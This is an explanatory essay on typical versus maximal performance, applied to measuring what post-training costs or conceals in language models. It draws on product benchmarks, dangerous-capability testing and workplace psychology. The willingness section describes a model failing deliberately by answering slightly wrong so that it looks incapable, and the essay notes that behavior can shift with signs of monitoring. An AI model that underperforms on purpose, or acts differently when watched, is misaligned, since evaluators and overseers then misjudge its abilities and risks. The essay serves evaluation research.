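# Typical and Maximal Performance in Measuring What Post-Training Costs or Hides

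## What a model usually does and what it can do

Typical performance is how well a person or machine does under ordinary conditions. Maximal performance is the best either one does under stated conditions meant to bring out full ability. Psychologists drew this distinction for tests of people, but it now matters for language models too, because developers change them a great deal between the first stage of training and release. A released model may score lower on a test than an earlier version, either because it has lost an ability or because the test failed to bring that ability out.

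Two products from the American company Anthropic illustrate the problem. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on November 9, 2026, describes them as the same underlying model. Any customer can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that do security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. The safeguards that separate the two products are classifiers, programs outside the model that flag risky requests. According to the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, a flagged cybersecurity query normally goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and a flagged biology query to Opus 5. Someone who asks Fable 5.2 for help with a cyberattack and gets a weak answer may therefore have tested a different model. The page gives scores on its two cybersecurity benchmarks for Mythos 5.2 but not for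 Fable 5.2.

How much the safeguards lower a score depends on the test. Anthropic reports nearly equal scores for Fable 5.2 (74.6%) and Mythos 5.2 (75.3%) on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of tasks taken from scientific research. The previous versions differed more on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose 66 tasks include physics simulation, formal proofs and work on graphics chips. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the 5.1 models, gives Mythos 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, each with a standard error of up to two points. Both models have the same weights (the numbers set by training), so lost ability cannot explain the gap. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the cybersecurity safeguards intervened, and observes that none of the listed kinds of task involves cybersecurity.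 The post also quotes Anthropic as saying that, on some other benchmarks, it gave Fable 5.1 a zero for every task where the safeguards intervened.

Most users seldom encounter this. When Anthropic first split a model this way, in June 2026, it reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. A benchmark of hard technical problems can trigger them more often than ordinary use does.

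The psychologist Lee Cronbach distinguished two kinds of test in his mid-twentieth-century textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing*. A test of maximal performance asks people to do as well as they can. In an arithmetic exam, for example, candidates know they are being tested, know what counts as a good answer, and have a reason to try. A test of typical performance, such as a questionnaire about habits or a record of several weeks' work, measures what people ordinarily do. Someone who types fast in an exam may type slowly on a normal afternoon, and studies of workers have measured how much the two kinds of score differ. For a language model, the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts take the place of the examiner's instructions and the candidate's motivation. A model's maximal score is always the best score under the conditions someone has tried.

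### From base model to released model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The model learns to predict text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model.

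A base model continues text, so when given a question, it may write an answer or it may write more questions, since questions in its training data often came in lists. A tester who prompts it like a chatbot can therefore get a useless reply even if the model can solve the problem. Testers usually put a few solved problems before the new one, so that the most natural continuation is another solution.

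Post-training covers everything that developers do to the weights afterwards, and its main steps work differently.

- In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples. For a chat model these are mostly requests paired with good responses, from which the model picks up the form of a helpful reply.
- In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and the developer rewards the better ones, which makes similar outputs more frequent. When the reward comes from people's preferences between answers, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback.
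- For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result, by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such checks in place of human judgment.
- In refusal training, the developer uses examples or rewards to make the model decline harmful requests.

Developers alternate between these steps and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, more than from larger models alone. Evaluators therefore have to weigh any ability a model loses in post-training against the abilities that post-training adds or makes reliable.

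Refusal training changes a model's weights and the classifiers around Fable do not, but either can cause a failure on a test the model could otherwise pass. Developers therefore also keep a helpful-only model, which follows instructions without refusing harmful ones. Mythos, a product for approved customers, still declines some requests, so even its score may be lower than the underlying model's maximum.

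### Elicitation

Elicitation is anything a tester does to bring out a model's ability. It includes better prompts, worked examples, tools, more attempts, more time to reason, and fine-tuning on similar tasks. It also includes the harness, the software around the model that passes it tool outputs and lets it take further steps. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a tester measured and the score the model would have reached with better elicitation.

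The gap between what a model usually does and what it can do can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI can do, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation applies only to one test setup. It cites work by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain agent tasks much more than changing the model version did.

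More reasoning effort does not always raise a model's score, because the score can depend on things other than the ability being measured. FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 software tasks, fails any solution that changes files outside the task, even when the extra change is correct. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 scored best on it at medium reasoning effort. At higher effort, the model met the correctness criteria more often but also made more small, unrequested edits, and its overall score fell. An instruction to be brief reduced these edits, but Anthropic published the scores without it to leave the official test unchanged. That is a reasonable way to compare models under common rules, but the published score is not Fable 5.1's best.

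### The alignment tax and the danger test

Two disputes depend on the difference between typical and maximal performance. The first is about the alignment tax, also called the safety tax, which is the ability a model loses, or is said to lose, when a developer trains it to be helpful or safe. People who claim such a tax compare a model's scores before and after some part of post-training and interpret a drop as lost ability. If the tax is real and large, developers have a reason to do less of that training, and users get worse work from safer models.

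Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. The evaluator has to find abilities that refusal training may have hidden. Anthropic's tests for biological and chemical weapons use two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the second if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached the first threshold but not the second. Safeguards and release decisions depend on such judgments, so they won't account for an ability that the tests miss.

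Weak elicitation pushes these results in different directions. Suppose a base model would score 60 on a test under the best available elicitation, and the post-trained model made from it would score 55, so the true tax is 5 points. Suppose also that a score of 50 marks a danger threshold, and that poor elicitation lowers a model's score by 10 points.

| Elicitation | Base model | Post-trained model | Apparent effect of post-training | Post-trained model against the danger threshold |
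|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good for both | 60 | 55 | Loss of 5 | Above |
| Weak for the base model | 50 | 55 | Gain of 5 | Above |
| Weak for the post-trained model | 60 | 45 | Loss of 15 | Below |
| Equally weak for both | 50 | 45 | Loss of 5 | Below |

Weak elicitation of the base model hides the tax, and here even makes it look like a gain. If the post-trained model is the one weakly elicited, the measured tax triples here, and the same low score makes the model look safe. A careless tester could wrongly conclude from a single set of results both that safety training severely reduces capability and that the released model is harmless.

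Research on mathematical reasoning offers a real case of the error on the base model's side, in which the ordinary way of drawing answers understated what base models could do. A language model produces probabilities, and there is more than one way to draw an answer from them. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du sharpened the base model's distribution by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power. With a power of four, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. There are too many possible answers to list, so their procedure repeatedly rewrites part of a draft and accepts or rejects each change according to these probabilities. It uses more computation than ordinary sampling but doesn't change the model's weights. In single attempts, base models sampled this way nearly matched models trained with reinforcement learning on the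 kind of task used in that training, and sometimes outperformed them on other kinds.

Papers disagree about how far this generalizes. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced the main result and attributed to sampling a substantial part of the gains usually credited to reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found mixed results. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the method raised the accuracy of three base models by 2.35 to 3.50 percentage points. On the harder problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, it did not recover the gain from reinforcement learning for either size of Qwen3 model tested. With the larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored 16.67% on the 2024 problems and 20.42% on the 2025 problems, below the 20.00% and 23.33% achieved by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. A year of AIME has only thirty problems,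 so these differences amount to about one problem each and are weak evidence about which method is better. The failure to match the model trained with reinforcement learning is more informative. Ordinary sampling can understate what a base model can do, but that does not account for everything post-training adds.

Better sampling also helps post-trained models. *Scalable Power Sampling* applied the technique to DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and scores rose on all three benchmarks, though by less than for models without that training. Using the better sampler only on the base model therefore makes post-training look somewhat worse than it is. Blocked requests also make post-training look worse. Anyone who compared Fable 5.1 with its base model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would blame post-training for about five points that were lost because a classifier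 blocked requests.

A model can perform below its best in a danger test because of problems with the harness, the software through which it is run. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for the newer models, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on demanding biological and chemical problems. In a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said that they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also reported serious operational problems, which Anthropic traced to particular product surfaces and tool use, and not necessarily to the model's capability. The harness may therefore explain some of the low scores, but the quoted results do not show how much. Better software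 would not have removed every weakness, because Anthropic also saw real failures of judgment, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of the second threshold, but was not convinced that this kind of exercise would give advance warning of a model that crossed it.

As the last row of the table shows, the tester's task differs between the two disputes. A tax is the difference between two models' scores, so it stays the same if elicitation falls equally short for both. Equal shortfalls are hard to arrange because a base model and a chat model need different prompts to do their best, but a tester can at least aim for them. A danger test compares one model's score with a fixed threshold, so there is no second shortfall to cancel the error, and every point the tester fails to elicit makes a verdict of safe more likely.

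## How far usual and best performance differ in people

Cronbach wrote that a typical test investigates "not what the person can do but what he does" (quoted in Klehe and Latham, 2008, *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*). He used courtesy to illustrate how this differs from a maximal test. An applicant can be polite throughout an interview, but an employer needs to know whether they stay polite in daily work.

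Psychologists define the qualities they measure in the same two ways. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes intelligence as the most people can do with full effort, and a personality trait as what they do on average over time. With a good reason, a quiet person may be more outgoing than a talkative one for an evening and still count as less extraverted. According to *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations*, personality questionnaires cover behavior under little outside pressure, while intelligence tests put people under a great deal of it through time limits and a controlled room. That difference alone can weaken the correlation between personality and intelligence scores.

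### From tests to work

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction to work in *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (1988). In their account, a period of work shows maximal performance when it meets three conditions, each limiting one of the choices that make up motivation.

- The person knows that someone is evaluating the work. This fixes the direction of effort, since few people turn to something else while a supervisor watches.
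- The person has received an instruction to do their best and accepts it. This raises the level of effort.
- The period is short enough for the person to stay focused, so differences in persistence have little time to show.

Under these conditions everyone should try hard, so differences between people's results should come mainly from ability. On an ordinary day none of the conditions holds, and differences in motivation also affect the results.

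Sackett and colleagues studied supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by how many items a cashier scanned on average and how many entries the cashier had to cancel during ordinary shifts. They measured maximal performance by speed and accuracy during timed observations. The two measures correlated only slightly, so a timed trial didn't reliably show who worked fastest on a normal shift. Supervisors' ratings matched the maximal measure better than the typical one, perhaps because cashiers worked harder when a supervisor was near.

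DuBois, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli followed this up in *Further Exploration of Typical and Maximum Performance Criteria* (1993). If maximal performance mostly reflects ability, a test of general mental ability should predict it better than it predicts typical performance. They found that it did, but only slightly. Witt and Spitzmüller found a sharper contrast in *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007). Among 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees, mental ability was related to maximal performance but not to typical performance.

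None of this showed that people try harder under maximal conditions. A timed trial differs from a shift in other ways, and any of those differences could have changed how the cashiers ranked. To test whether effort was the cause, researchers had to measure it while people worked.

### Five observed minutes

Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007), did this with 138 participants, most of them psychology students. They asked each participant to imagine working for a computer hardware retailer and to look up competitors' prices on two real websites. The task was easy to learn but tedious. The experimenters had blocked the sites' quick-search functions, so participants had to click through catalogues and tell apart products whose names differed by a single character. Eight other volunteers quit early and forfeited their reward.

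After ten minutes of practice, participants worked for 90 minutes, mostly alone, on a computer with games and open internet access. About 45 minutes in, the experimenter returned, watched for five minutes and left. Nobody told participants to do their best. If they asked, the experimenter said only that this was a check on how they were doing. The computer recorded every action. Klehe and Anderson excluded time spent on unrelated pages and any pause of more than 30 seconds from time on task. They also scored search strategy, giving more points to people who changed as little as possible between searches, for example by looking up the same product at the other retailer.

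| Measure | First unobserved period | Observed five minutes | Second unobserved period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Time on task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.54 | 10.63 | 7.87 |
| Search-strategy score | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Having the experimenter in the room, saying almost nothing, led participants to find 34% more prices per minute than in the first unobserved period and 24% more than in the second. It also kept their effort steady for the five observed minutes, whereas effort declined during both unobserved periods.

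Participants' search strategies, however, were no cleverer under observation than before it, and were less clever than afterwards. Klehe and Anderson suggest that the observer distracted participants or made them anxious.

Dividing prices per minute by the share of time on task gives a rough measure of speed while working. It comes to 0.93 prices per minute in the first period, 1.06 under observation and 1.19 in the second period. By this measure, the whole gain under observation over the second period came from spending more of the time on the task. Speed also rose from each period to the next, as it would if people were still improving with practice. Klehe and Anderson chose a task that people could learn in ten minutes to prevent this, but every participant went through the periods in the same order, so the experiment cannot rule out a practice effect.

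The correlations mostly changed as Sackett and colleagues had predicted, with effort mattering less under observation and knowledge and skill mattering more. Time on task correlated with performance at 0.59 and 0.55 in the unobserved periods and at 0.41 under observation. The correlation for scores on a test of relevant knowledge rose from 0.33 and 0.25 to 0.50, and the correlation for search strategy rose from 0.45 and 0.40 to 0.60.

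Klehe and Anderson then asked whether changes in motivation explained why performance dropped from observed to unobserved work. They predicted each person's unobserved performance from the observed score and checked which other measures improved the prediction. For the first period, only measures of effort did. For the second, both time on task and search strategy did, so motivation did not explain the whole gap, and some participants had also changed how they worked.

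### Best and usual rankings

The study also shows how much measurement error can exaggerate the difference between two rankings. Observed performance correlated at 0.65 with the first unobserved period and at 0.49 with the second, while the two unobserved periods correlated at 0.73. But at 0.87 prices per minute, the observed score is based on only about four prices per person, so one awkward product could change it considerably.

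Statisticians correct for such noise by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A measure with no random error has a reliability of 1. Klehe and Anderson report internal consistency, one estimate of reliability, of 0.75 for the first unobserved period, 0.69 for the observed one and 0.67 for the second unobserved one. With these values, the correlation of 0.65 rises to about 0.90 and that of 0.49 to about 0.72. Much of the apparent change in participants' ranking was therefore noise, though the second figure is low enough that there may also be a real difference.

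Usual and best performance are hard to compare fairly in ordinary workplaces. In a 2007 review, Sackett argued that a fair study would measure both reliably, in the same way, at the same level of detail and at the same time. Field studies rarely meet these conditions, and laboratory sessions are too short to show how people perform over the long term.

Klehe and Latham tried to meet these demands with 167 students in a Canadian MBA program. Classmates anonymously rated each student's teamwork on the same 13 behaviors, from 0 (almost never) to 4 (almost always). For the maximal measure, teammates on a five-day project gave the ratings, and students knew throughout that these would count toward their grades. For the typical measure, members of the student's study group rated the previous four months, during which nobody had expected to be rated. The average rating was 3.37 in the project and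 3.20 in the study group, a difference of just over a third of a standard deviation. Ability predicted both scores, but motivation predicted only the typical one. The two scores correlated at 0.34. Since different people gave the two sets of ratings, some of the mismatch may reflect disagreement among raters rather than a change in the student's behavior.

In their meta-analysis *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, Beus and Whitman (2012) estimated a corrected correlation of 0.42 between typical and maximal performance. The correlation varied with task complexity, the type of performance measure and the study setting, so in any one job it could be well above or below 0.42. The three aspects of timing they examined made no meaningful difference. They also confirmed that ability is more closely related to maximal than to typical performance.

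Suppose that both kinds of performance follow a bell curve and that the tests contain no error. With a correlation of 0.42, the person with the higher maximal performance in a random pair also has the higher usual performance about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. (For a correlation *r*, the probability is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.) If an employer picks the ten people with the highest maximal performance out of a hundred, about three of them will be among the top ten in ordinary work, compared with one if the employer picks at random. Real tests contain error, so an employer would do somewhat worse.

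The correlation between usual and best performance measures how closely the two go together, not how far people fall below their best. If an observer made every worker exactly 0.2 prices per minute faster, the correlation would be perfect even though everyone had improved. In a note to their article, Beus and Whitman convert a correlation of 0.42 into an effect size of 0.93 and treat it as confirming a strong distinction between the two. But the conversion gives a larger number for a stronger correlation, so 0.93 also describes how closely they go together. It does not mean that people's best is 0.93 standard deviations above their usual level.

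Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, point out that job applicants take selection tests under maximal conditions, while the job ratings used to check those tests usually cover ordinary work. They suggest that this mismatch helps explain why selection tests have seldom accounted for more than 25% of the variation in job performance, a correlation of about 0.50.

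This explanation assumes that supervisors see ordinary work, and the cashier study gives some reason to doubt that. If supervisors mostly see people at their best, the test and the rating both lean toward maximal performance, and something else must explain why the test predicts the rating weakly. One possibility is that ordinary performance changes over time. Cascio and Aguinis cite a study of sewing machine operators whose output in one month correlated less and less with their output in later months, although the work was routine.

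### Why an observed best is not a ceiling

Sackett and colleagues regarded typical and maximal performance as the ends of a continuum, so a measurement can only be more or less maximal than another. Klehe and Anderson's observer stayed for five minutes, while Klehe and Latham's project lasted five days. Klehe and Latham chose the longer period to get more reliable ratings, although they knew it differed less from ordinary work and so might produce smaller effects.

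Even in the five-minute version, participants did not give full effort. Those who were observed were still off task 18% of the time, and those who spent more time on the task still did better. Klehe and Anderson acknowledge that their manipulation could have been stronger, and conclude that a pure measure of ability may be hard to obtain. Most studies have not asked participants whether they tried harder in the maximal condition. Klehe and Latham did ask, and students reported modestly more effort, focus and awareness of evaluation during the project (3.16 against 2.90 on a scale from 0 to 4). *Understanding and Assessing Cultural Intelligence* (2021) applied the three conditions to its own test and acknowledged that there was "no guarantee" that people had done their best.

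More pressure does not always improve performance. In another experiment, Klehe, Anderson and Hoefnagels (2007) found that maximal conditions could lower performance on a task that people thought difficult or had not yet learned well. Experts sometimes choke when they attend too closely to what they are doing, and *Quantifying social performance* (2023) concludes that in social situations maximum effort does not always produce maximum performance. A tester who only adds pressure may therefore fail to measure a person's best performance.

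A single high score can also overstate what someone can do. Sackett's 2007 review defined maximal performance as what a person can produce on demand. In its basketball example, a player who makes seven out of ten free throws when concentrating, and once happens to make ten in a row, has a maximal performance of seven. Some studies have used the highest value in an employee's ordinary record as the maximal measure, which can be inflated by luck.

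A repeatable high score shows that a person can do at least that well. A low score, even under all three conditions, is weaker evidence about the limit of their ability, because the person might do better with more practice, a stronger reason to try, less anxiety or a method nobody had shown them.

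## Defining cost and concealment so that they can be measured

People in Klehe and Anderson's study did more work when observed because they spent more of their time on the task. A language model can also score below its ability. It may refuse the task or answer a different question, it may stop after too little computation, or the tester may have set the task up badly, with a confusing prompt or a missing tool. The first cause, willingness, roughly matches the direction of a person's effort, and the second, computation, matches how hard and how long the person works. The third, the tester's skill, has no counterpart in the human studies, because participants who heard a short instruction knew what to do.

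### Willingness

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, separate willingness from ability. They say a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They don't assume that a model has intentions. An output counts as an attempt at addition if addition explains it better than any other activity would, and they offer a behavioral test for this. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it was adding, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, and stay the same when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus". A model instructed to answer 57 to everything would also get the original sum right, but it would still answer 57 for 24 + 34.

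An evaluator following Harding and Sharadin's procedure asks a model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards every output that was not an attempt, and looks for conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the rest. Refusals therefore don't count against the model. But if it refuses 95 of 100 questions, the evaluator has only five answers to judge, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model's attempts cover a very narrow range.

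Deliberate failure is harder to catch with the behavioral test. A model that always gave the correct sum plus one would respond to every change in the numbers and to no change in the wording, so it would look like a model that tries to add but can't. Harding and Sharadin accept that the test is only one way of finding the best explanation, and that evaluators may also have to examine a model's internal computation.

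The background conditions include everything outside the weights, such as the prompt, the sampling method and any content filter. A filter that blocked every harmful output would remove an ability from the product but not from the model.

### Computation and the tester's skill

Cognitive scientists call what a creature knows its competence, and what it does with that knowledge its performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives two examples of why the difference matters. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Poor motor control had been hiding what they knew. A chimpanzee that grows up among English speakers does not learn to speak, perhaps only because it has the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language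 to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Removing a constraint can reveal an ability or strengthen the case that there is none. Firestone asked researchers to allow for such constraints when they compare people with machines.

The linguist Roni Katzir rejected the distinction for language models. A person who loses track of a long sentence can recover with more time. But a model's next-word probabilities follow entirely from its design, its weights and the text so far, so in Katzir's words "further time and resources are of no use" to it. This is true of a single prediction. When a model writes out its reasoning, however, each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so more computation can help it much as more time helps a person.

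Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, quote Katzir's argument and offer evidence against it. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A tester can read those probabilities directly, or quote the words to the model and ask what is likely to come next. To answer, the model must also be able to report on its own predictions.

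Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models, three of them from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and on four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence
- choosing the more plausible of two endings, such as whether an archer released an arrow or an interview
- judging whether a single sentence is good English
- picking the better of two sentences

Measuring a model's probabilities directly nearly always gave better results than prompting it. The two methods agreed less as the task and the wording of the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a prompt does not prove that it lacks the knowledge. They suggested that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to strings of words, and its performance in how it responds to prompts.

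Their models were small or old by current standards and were given no worked examples, so the difference may be smaller today. Testers also can't always use the better method. Two days before the paper's acceptance, OpenAI stopped letting outsiders look up the probability of any token they chose for one of its models. A task such as breaking into a computer network also has no single correct answer whose probability a tester could look up. For most of the abilities that matter in practice, the result still depends on how well the tester prompts the model.

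### Two scores and a budget

Formal definitions of ability differ on whether it is an average or a maximum. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines it as typical performance, counting a capability as present if a model's average score across a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. The paper also distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. A latent capability can fail the averaging test, as an absent one does.

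In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through computational algorithms. They base this definition on their definition of human intelligence. For people, they cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between intelligence and typical engagement in intellectual activity.

To make the definition measurable, they require a novel, standardized task with objective scoring. These conditions are hard to combine with elicitation. Using the same procedure for every model would put either the base model or the chat model at a disadvantage, and worked examples and fine-tuning make a task less novel. A tester can avoid the first problem by standardizing the search for a good method and letting the method differ between models.

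Two definitions follow from this.

- **Typical performance** is a model's average score over ordinary prompts and settings.
- **Maximal performance** is its best score over a stated set of elicitation methods, within a stated budget. The tester chooses the method on one set of tasks and reports its score on another.

The separate tasks guard against luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts, each on its own set of 100 tasks, and every prompt gives the model a 50% chance of success on each task. By chance alone, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 59% on average. On new tasks, the winning prompt will score about 50%, so reporting the 59% would overstate the model's success rate by about nine percentage points.

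For the budget, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the details that describe a test, including the exact model version, the means of access, settings such as temperature (which controls how random the answers are), the tools, and any limit on tokens or queries. A maximal score also depends on how long skilled people spent looking for a better method, so a report should give that time too.

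With these definitions, the cost of post-training is the fall in maximal performance from the base model to the post-trained one. Concealment is the gap between the post-trained model's typical and maximal performance. A hypothetical example shows how much the two can differ.

| Invented scores | Ordinary prompts | Best elicitation within the budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 62 | 22 |
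| Post-trained model | 58 | 61 | 3 |
| Change | +18 | −1 | −19 |

The typical comparison shows a gain of 18 points and the maximal one a loss of 1. Both are correct, because post-training took almost nothing away and let ordinary users reach an ability that had previously needed an expert's prompt. The gap between typical and maximal performance shrank by 19 points, and subtracting the 1 point of lost ability leaves the 18-point gain.

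Now suppose the questions concern a hazardous subject and the developer also trains the model to refuse most of them. Its ordinary score might drop to 10 while its best score stays at 61. Comparing ordinary scores would show a loss of 30 points, although the true cost is still 1 point. The 51 points between the model's ordinary and best scores would be concealed ability.

A cost of one point is also hard to detect. On a test of 500 tasks, each model's maximal score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 3 points. Reducing that to half a point would take roughly 19,000 tasks, or fewer if the two models tend to fail on the same ones. Most claims of a small alignment tax, or of none, therefore need far more data than a typical benchmark provides.

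### How training moves probabilities

Fine-tuning is one of the methods a tester may use, but it complicates the definition of maximal performance because training can teach an ability as well as reveal one. Li and Liu (2026) try to separate these effects in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so asking whether it could ever produce a certain answer is not very informative. Li and Liu ask instead about the model's accessible support, the set of behaviors it can practically produce with finite sampling, search and training. They call post-training that only changes how often those behaviors occur capability elicitation, though here the developer does the eliciting rather than a tester. They call post-training that enlarges the set capability creation.

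For changes within the set, they use a known result about reinforcement learning. Developers often reward good answers but also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The best balance between reward and penalty is

q*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

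Here p₀(y|x) is the base model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and q* is the probability after training. R is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The smaller β is, the further a given reward moves the model.

For example, a base model might solve a problem in 0.1% of its attempts. Training with β = 0.2 gives a reward of 1 for a solution and 0 for anything else. The formula multiplies the weight of solutions by exp(5), or about 148, which raises it from 0.001 to 0.148. All other answers together keep a weight of 0.999. The new probability of a solution is 0.148 divided by 1.147, or about 13%. Someone who tried each model a few times would probably conclude that training had created the ability, although the base model already solved the problem once in a thousand attempts.

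A penalty has the opposite effect. If a behavior occurs in 20% of the base model's answers and training gives it a reward of −1, its probability falls to about 0.17%. A tester would then have less than a 2% chance of seeing it in ten attempts, but about an 81% chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Under this formula, training can never reduce a probability to zero, but it can make a behavior too rare to find reliably in the number of attempts a tester can make. With β at 0.1, the same penalty leaves the behavior in about one answer in 88,000, and a tester would have only about a 1% chance of seeing it in 1,000 attempts.

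Willingness, computation and the tester's skill all affect this calculation. Refusal training lowers the reward for compliance. More computation allows more attempts. A better prompt changes x, and therefore every probability in the formula. A tester who finds a prompt that produces the behavior in 10% of answers will probably see it within 20 attempts.

The formula describes an ideal end point, which real training may not reach. It also treats each prompt separately, but real training changes weights that all prompts share and so can damage or improve behaviors unrelated to any reward. Li and Liu apply the formula only where the trained model stays close to the base model. The formula shows how training could hide an ability without destroying it, but not that any particular training run did so.

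Some behaviors are rare because the model must first get through a series of unlikely steps, and a reward cannot fix this on its own. Li and Liu describe these behaviors as lying behind barriers. If a task takes 20 steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If a program checks every step and lets the model retry the ones it gets wrong, the model needs about 40 tries in total, on average. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so whether it can feasibly complete the task depends on the harness.

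Many researchers would object that reinforcement learning does create abilities, since a model can discover solutions that no person demonstrated. Li and Liu agree that it can play a part, but they attribute the new abilities to what accompanies the reward, such as search, tools or feedback from an environment. Similarly, they argue that supervised fine-tuning on examples from a stronger model or a long search can teach a model behaviors it would never have produced otherwise. If testers fine-tune a model to bring out its best performance, and their examples show how to solve the test problems, the score may measure what the testers taught it.

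The boundary between elicitation and creation also depends on how many attempts a tester can make. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts will probably see the behavior that training reduced to 0.17%, but one who makes ten probably won't. Li and Liu accept this and say that accessible support has no "unique estimator". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) draws two boundaries instead of one. Below the lower boundary are tasks on which a model has practically no chance of success, and above the upper one are tasks that it solves reliably. The paper's main analysis leaves out the tasks in between, but those include the rare successes that are often central to disputes about lost and hidden ability. A tester can avoid choosing a boundary by reporting the success rate for several different numbers of attempts.

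### Capability and propensity

Some researchers doubt that any single score, typical or maximal, measures an ability. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that abilities are dispositions, like fragility. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if struck hard enough, and an engineer measures its fragility by varying the force. To measure an AI system's disposition, a tester should likewise vary the context and record how the probability of a behavior changes. Voudouris and colleagues write this probability as p(v|π, θ), where v is the behavior, π the relevant features of the context and θ the system's properties.

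They use the same formula to separate capabilities from propensities. A capability shows in how behavior varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of steps in an arithmetic problem. A propensity shows in how behavior varies with incentives, such as whether the user gives a moral justification for a request or whether there are signs of monitoring. This distinction differs from the one between typical and maximal performance. A model may get a low typical score because it finds the task too hard or because it is inclined to do something else. In a maximal test, the tester tries to make the incentives as favorable as possible, so that the remaining failures come from the demands.

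A propensity needs its own mathematics, because a model can have too much of it as well as too little. In the usual model of ability, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance changes, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

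P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the propensity, and success is likely only when θ falls in an ideal band between the limits L and U. The factor A, together with an adjustment to a for narrow bands, makes success certain in the middle of the band. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 option is best because it is worth $15 on average, more than either of the others. A very cautious model chooses badly by taking the $10, as does a reckless one that gambles on the $500. If U rises to infinity, no propensity is too strong, and the formula reduces to the usual model of ability.

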